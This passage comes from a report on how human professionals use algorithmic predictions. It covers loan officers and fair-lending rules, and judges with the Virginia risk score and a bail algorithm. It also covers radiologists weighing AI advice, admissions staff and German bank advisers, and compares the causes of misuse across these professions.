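| The model | 11% | 16% |
| Officers who wrongly refuse 25% of them | 10.75% | 14.5% |
| Officers who wrongly refuse 40% of them | 11.5% | 19% |

Officers may narrow the gap between the groups or widen it, depending on how careful they are, and there is some evidence for both. The officers in Steffen and colleagues' study used soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, so a meeting may help people on whom the model has little data. But officers with limited attention at a large Chinese bank were quicker to reject applicants of low status, and the car lender's underwriters did worst relative to the machine on loans that were hard to forecast.

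Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officers every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. UK law allows a policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They think a flag is easier to justify than withholding an uncertain prediction, because the applicant still benefits from whatever information the prediction provides.

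The flag could still harm the same applicants if officers mistake uncertainty for risk, as they may with a wide interval. Sargeant and colleagues assume that officers have had training on what the flag means, and they accept that the flag might not improve decisions.

Their measure of uncertainty also fits lending poorly. They use Shannon entropy, which for a PD of *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

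Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the outcome and 1 when the PD is 50%. At a PD of 6%, it is 0.33, whether the interval runs from 3% to 11% or from 5.6% to 6.4%. It is therefore the same for the bakery, for which the bank has few comparable borrowers, as for a firm with the same PD in a well-documented industry. At a PD of 25%, entropy rises to 0.81, so a flag based on it would mostly mark applicants whom the bank should refuse anyway. A lender that wants to warn officers about sparse data needs a measure of how precise the PD is. Using such a measure could change which groups receive the most flags, and it could also change the legal risk.

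### What is known about the effect on staff

Most of these incentives are inferences from legal texts. The evidence is better on how regulation affects the people who build and check credit models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about lenders' efforts to prevent discrimination. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule.

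Every interviewee from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams typically check whether a model's variables could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. For the riskiest models, they also compare results between groups. Lenders often lack data on applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method the CFPB described in a paper.

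If a model produces a large gap, many lenders look for an alternative that has a smaller gap and predicts almost as well. Most interviewees said their firms did this by removing one variable at a time and refitting the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those that lost no more than 1% or 2% in performance.

Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regular examinations drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One lawyer worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

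The fair-lending teams could advise but not always decide, because executives could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Some developers refused to give up even a little accuracy for fairness, though one interviewee pointed out that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Some lenders didn't let developers see the results of the discrimination tests. They told developers only that the model had to change, so the developers had to guess how.

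If examinations matter this much, the 2026 model-risk guidance may have less influence than the documents it replaced, since supervisors have promised not to criticise banks for ignoring it. But Black and colleagues studied how lenders test models, not how officers use them. They also recruited some interviewees through professional contacts, who may take fair lending more seriously than most.

The evidence on loan officers themselves is only suggestive. A reader of BankersOnline asked whether examiners look for discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. The reply was that OCC examiners reportedly did use this figure, although it was not in their written procedures. This is an undated rumour, but it suggests that lenders may limit overrides to satisfy an unpublished rule. Written rules can also have little effect, as the vague override reports at the Swiss banks showed.

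The clearest case of regulation changing who decides on loans is the interest rate cap that helped persuade the Chinese lender to bring back its loan officers, though the cap had nothing to do with models.

The recent changes in the law could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare overrides at US national banks before and after April 2026, when the OCC withdrew its guidance. In Europe, Article 14 will apply to loans to individuals but not to loans to companies. If officers at the same bank start to overrule the model more often on personal loans after December 2027, but not on company loans, Article 14 is a likely cause. The bank's repayment records would then help show whether the extra approvals were good.

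## Whether judges, doctors and other professionals use models the same way

Many loan officers earn more when they approve loans, so it is hard to tell how much of their misuse of models comes from their pay. Judges, radiologists and admissions officers also see a model's output and make the final decision, but they earn no commission on it. If these professionals also misuse models, banks can't solve the whole problem by changing how they pay loan officers.

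### Virginia's judges and the risk score

In 2002, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom state guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of these people out of jail and prison. Like a credit scorecard, the score added up points for facts such as age, employment and past convictions. If the total fell below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. Judges could find the score further into the file, but they weren't told what chance of reoffending it represented.

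Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the risk score, but found no detectable fall in crime or imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, and the share fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. One judge, when asked about the score, compared using it to going to a psychic.

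The judges don't seem to have had better information about who would reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac built their own forecast of reoffending from a wider set of court records, and it didn't help explain which recommendations judges ignored, but the offender's age did. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail than older ones with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Young people reoffend more, so the score counted youth heavily against them. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 points relative to older offenders, but it actually rose by 4.

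Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old despite a high risk score may therefore understand the score but have another aim, like the suppliers who seem to have accepted riskier customers to win orders. Anyone who measures only reoffending or only late payment will count these decisions as mistakes.

The score was also a weak predictor. In pairs of one offender who later reoffended and one who didn't, it rated the first as riskier only 58% of the time, according to the paper's 2023 appendix. A more complex model with more data was right 59% of the time, so Virginia's tool was close to the best available. But a credit model that ranked borrowers this poorly would hardly count as sound. Judges who had followed Virginia's score exactly might not have reduced crime by much.

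### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Bail decisions make it easier to tell a judge's mistakes from deliberate leniency, because the law gives the judge a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

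Some judges override the algorithm simply because they are stricter or more lenient than the people who set its cut-off. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest.

This runs into the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, which offers a way round it:

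1. For each judge, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again.
2. Draw a line through the 62 judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often defendants would misbehave if a judge released them all.
3. Repeat this for the defendants below each risk score. The results show how many would misbehave if the algorithm made the choice.

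Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

Even so, the judges as a group surprisingly seem to have detained people who were less likely to misbehave than those they released. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since they released 83%, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could partly be chance, but extrapolating differently gives 13.5%, which makes the judges look worse.

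These judges' pay did not depend on how many people they released. Their results resemble those of the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, who on their own did barely better than if they had approved every applicant.

### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were as likely as the others to override it, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree didn't predict who they were either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

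To see what the better judges did differently, Angelova and her co-authors trained models to predict judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Liu did with loan officers. The models of the better and weaker judges performed almost identically, so both groups used those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed the models of them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The rest of the file, such as notes on a defendant's mental health or address, seems to have helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

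The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak predictors of risk, such as an out-of-state address. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was also 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges showed no clear change. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

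Luck could also make some judges look better than their copies, because the researchers sorted the judges by results. But luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges. If a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse relative to the algorithm, the rate in that judge's later cases was about 0.7 points worse on average.

A bank that wanted to let only its best 10% of loan officers override the model would probably struggle to identify them. Angelova and her co-authors had about 600 cases per judge, more evidence than a bank would have on most loan officers, and still couldn't reliably grade individuals. They counted a judge as "better" than the algorithm unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse.

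The evidence from other professions is also mixed. Angelova and her co-authors cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Another study they cite found no measurable justification for most cases in which doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

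### Fear of blame without a sales bonus

Judges have careers to protect, even though they have no sales targets. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often put more people in jail with little benefit to public safety.

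A recommendation can also make judges more lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm. The officer in the earlier example had the same reason to follow the model, because the penalty for a default was smaller when the model had favoured the loan.

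Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the sentences the state's guidelines allowed, yet judges then gave shorter sentences on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. The score may also have changed judges' views of how dangerous these offenders were.

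People who follow a tool to protect themselves may keep following it when it gets worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US immigration officers on whom to detain. After June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention far more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. In a similar case, a bank that measures success by how closely loan officers follow its model would notice little wrong.

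### How much weight radiologists give to AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, revised in November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions didn't.

Agarwal and his co-authors attribute the first result to the two errors described earlier for loan specialists, automation neglect and double counting.

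Researchers can measure how much weight someone gives an AI by comparing the person's estimates with and without its prediction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. The AI then gives a warning that is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If this evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise fourfold to 6 to 1, or 86%. A radiologist who goes only to 75%, or 3 to 1, has doubled the odds. The weight on the AI is then one half, because 2 is 4 to the power ½.

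But the AI's warning may be based on the same shadow on the lung that the radiologist saw. If so, the warning adds less information, and perhaps should only double the odds.

| What the AI's warning adds | Correct estimate | Weight implied by an answer of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, which multiplies the odds by 4 | 86% | ½ |
| Partly the same evidence, which multiplies the odds by 2 | 75% | 1 |

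The same answer can therefore reflect neglect or good judgement. To tell which, researchers need many cases with a known diagnosis to work out how much the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own. They then find the weight on the AI's prediction that best fits the radiologist's answers across all the cases. The two errors can also offset each other. Someone who counts the shared evidence twice but gives the AI only half weight may reach the right estimate by accident, and correcting only one error would make it worse.

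Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. A bank could do the same only if it could tell in advance which applicants a loan officer would judge better than the model.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study of child-welfare hotline workers that supports the case for letting professionals use contextual information to override a model. The workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score shown to them was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Like the loan officer who hears about the bakery's hospital contract, they had other information to check the score against.

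### Admissions officers who barely reacted to the score

In the admissions experiment introduced earlier, staff saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two models, picked at random. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

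This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the experiment can't quite rule out an effect of one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and since only about 4% of these applicants got in, one point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The staff may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but ignored modest differences; the experiment can't show which. Ignoring the score would not necessarily have been a mistake, because the models used the university's past decisions to predict whom it would admit, not how well a student would do. A loan officer who ignores a probability of default, by contrast, loses information about repayment.

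The university also used the score only to direct staff's attention and set no cut-off. Loan officers might react much more strongly at a bank with a cut-off of 7.7%, where a PD of 6% and a PD of 9% lead to different recommendations. The experiment fits a wider pattern. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, finds that AI tools have had modest or no effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Bankers whose changes did no harm

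In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A model produced advice on investing in personal loans, and the bankers had the final say over it. Their changes significantly altered the type of advice but didn't lower its average quality.

The researchers then gave customers money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group got advice from the AI alone, another got advice from a banker working with the AI, and the third got the banker's version with no mention of AI.

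Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI. Yang and colleagues therefore doubt that customers saw the combination as more accurate than a person alone. In another online experiment, a human adviser seemed to make people more comfortable with the decision.

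A person can add value without improving on the model if customers would otherwise ignore good advice. A baker might accept a smaller, safer loan from an officer after dismissing the same offer from a website. But the comfort of dealing with a person could also make customers follow bad advice. Trusting the officer more also helps only customers who have a choice, not borrowers the bank has rejected.

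### Which causes are specific to lending

People can use a model poorly even when their pay doesn't depend on volume. Most bail judges and many radiologists used their own information badly or gave the AI too little weight, even though they had professional training and no sales target. Some loan officers would probably keep replacing good estimates with worse ones even if the bank paid them a fixed salary.

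Fear of blame also affects decisions outside lending, usually in the same direction. Courts, like banks, mostly see the mistakes that come from leniency, so judges and salaried loan officers both have a reason to be too strict. Lending is unusual because loan officers may instead earn a bonus for each loan, which rewards them for taking risks their employer may regret.

Misreading of uncertainty is harder to compare across professions. The hospital staff who confused the height of a forecast band with its width had no sales incentive. But Virginia's judges saw no probabilities, and the admissions officers saw only a score from 1 to 10, so neither group could misread an interval.

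These examples provide little evidence about the effect of friendship, because courts and hospitals seldom let professionals choose cases involving someone they know. But unequal treatment doesn't require a personal tie. When Virginia's score did not recommend an alternative punishment, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant one to Black offenders than to white offenders with similar scores and guideline sentences.

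The problem most likely to be specific to lending is that loan officers re-enter a customer's debts until the loan clears the cut-off, but something similar may happen elsewhere. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheet used to calculate the score, and either could have had views about the right sentence. Researchers who observed a police department and a criminal court, in work cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found that algorithms tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. None of the studies of judges measured whether anyone altered the inputs. The strength of the motive does seem peculiar to lending, since at the European bank changing one figure could turn a rejection into a fee.
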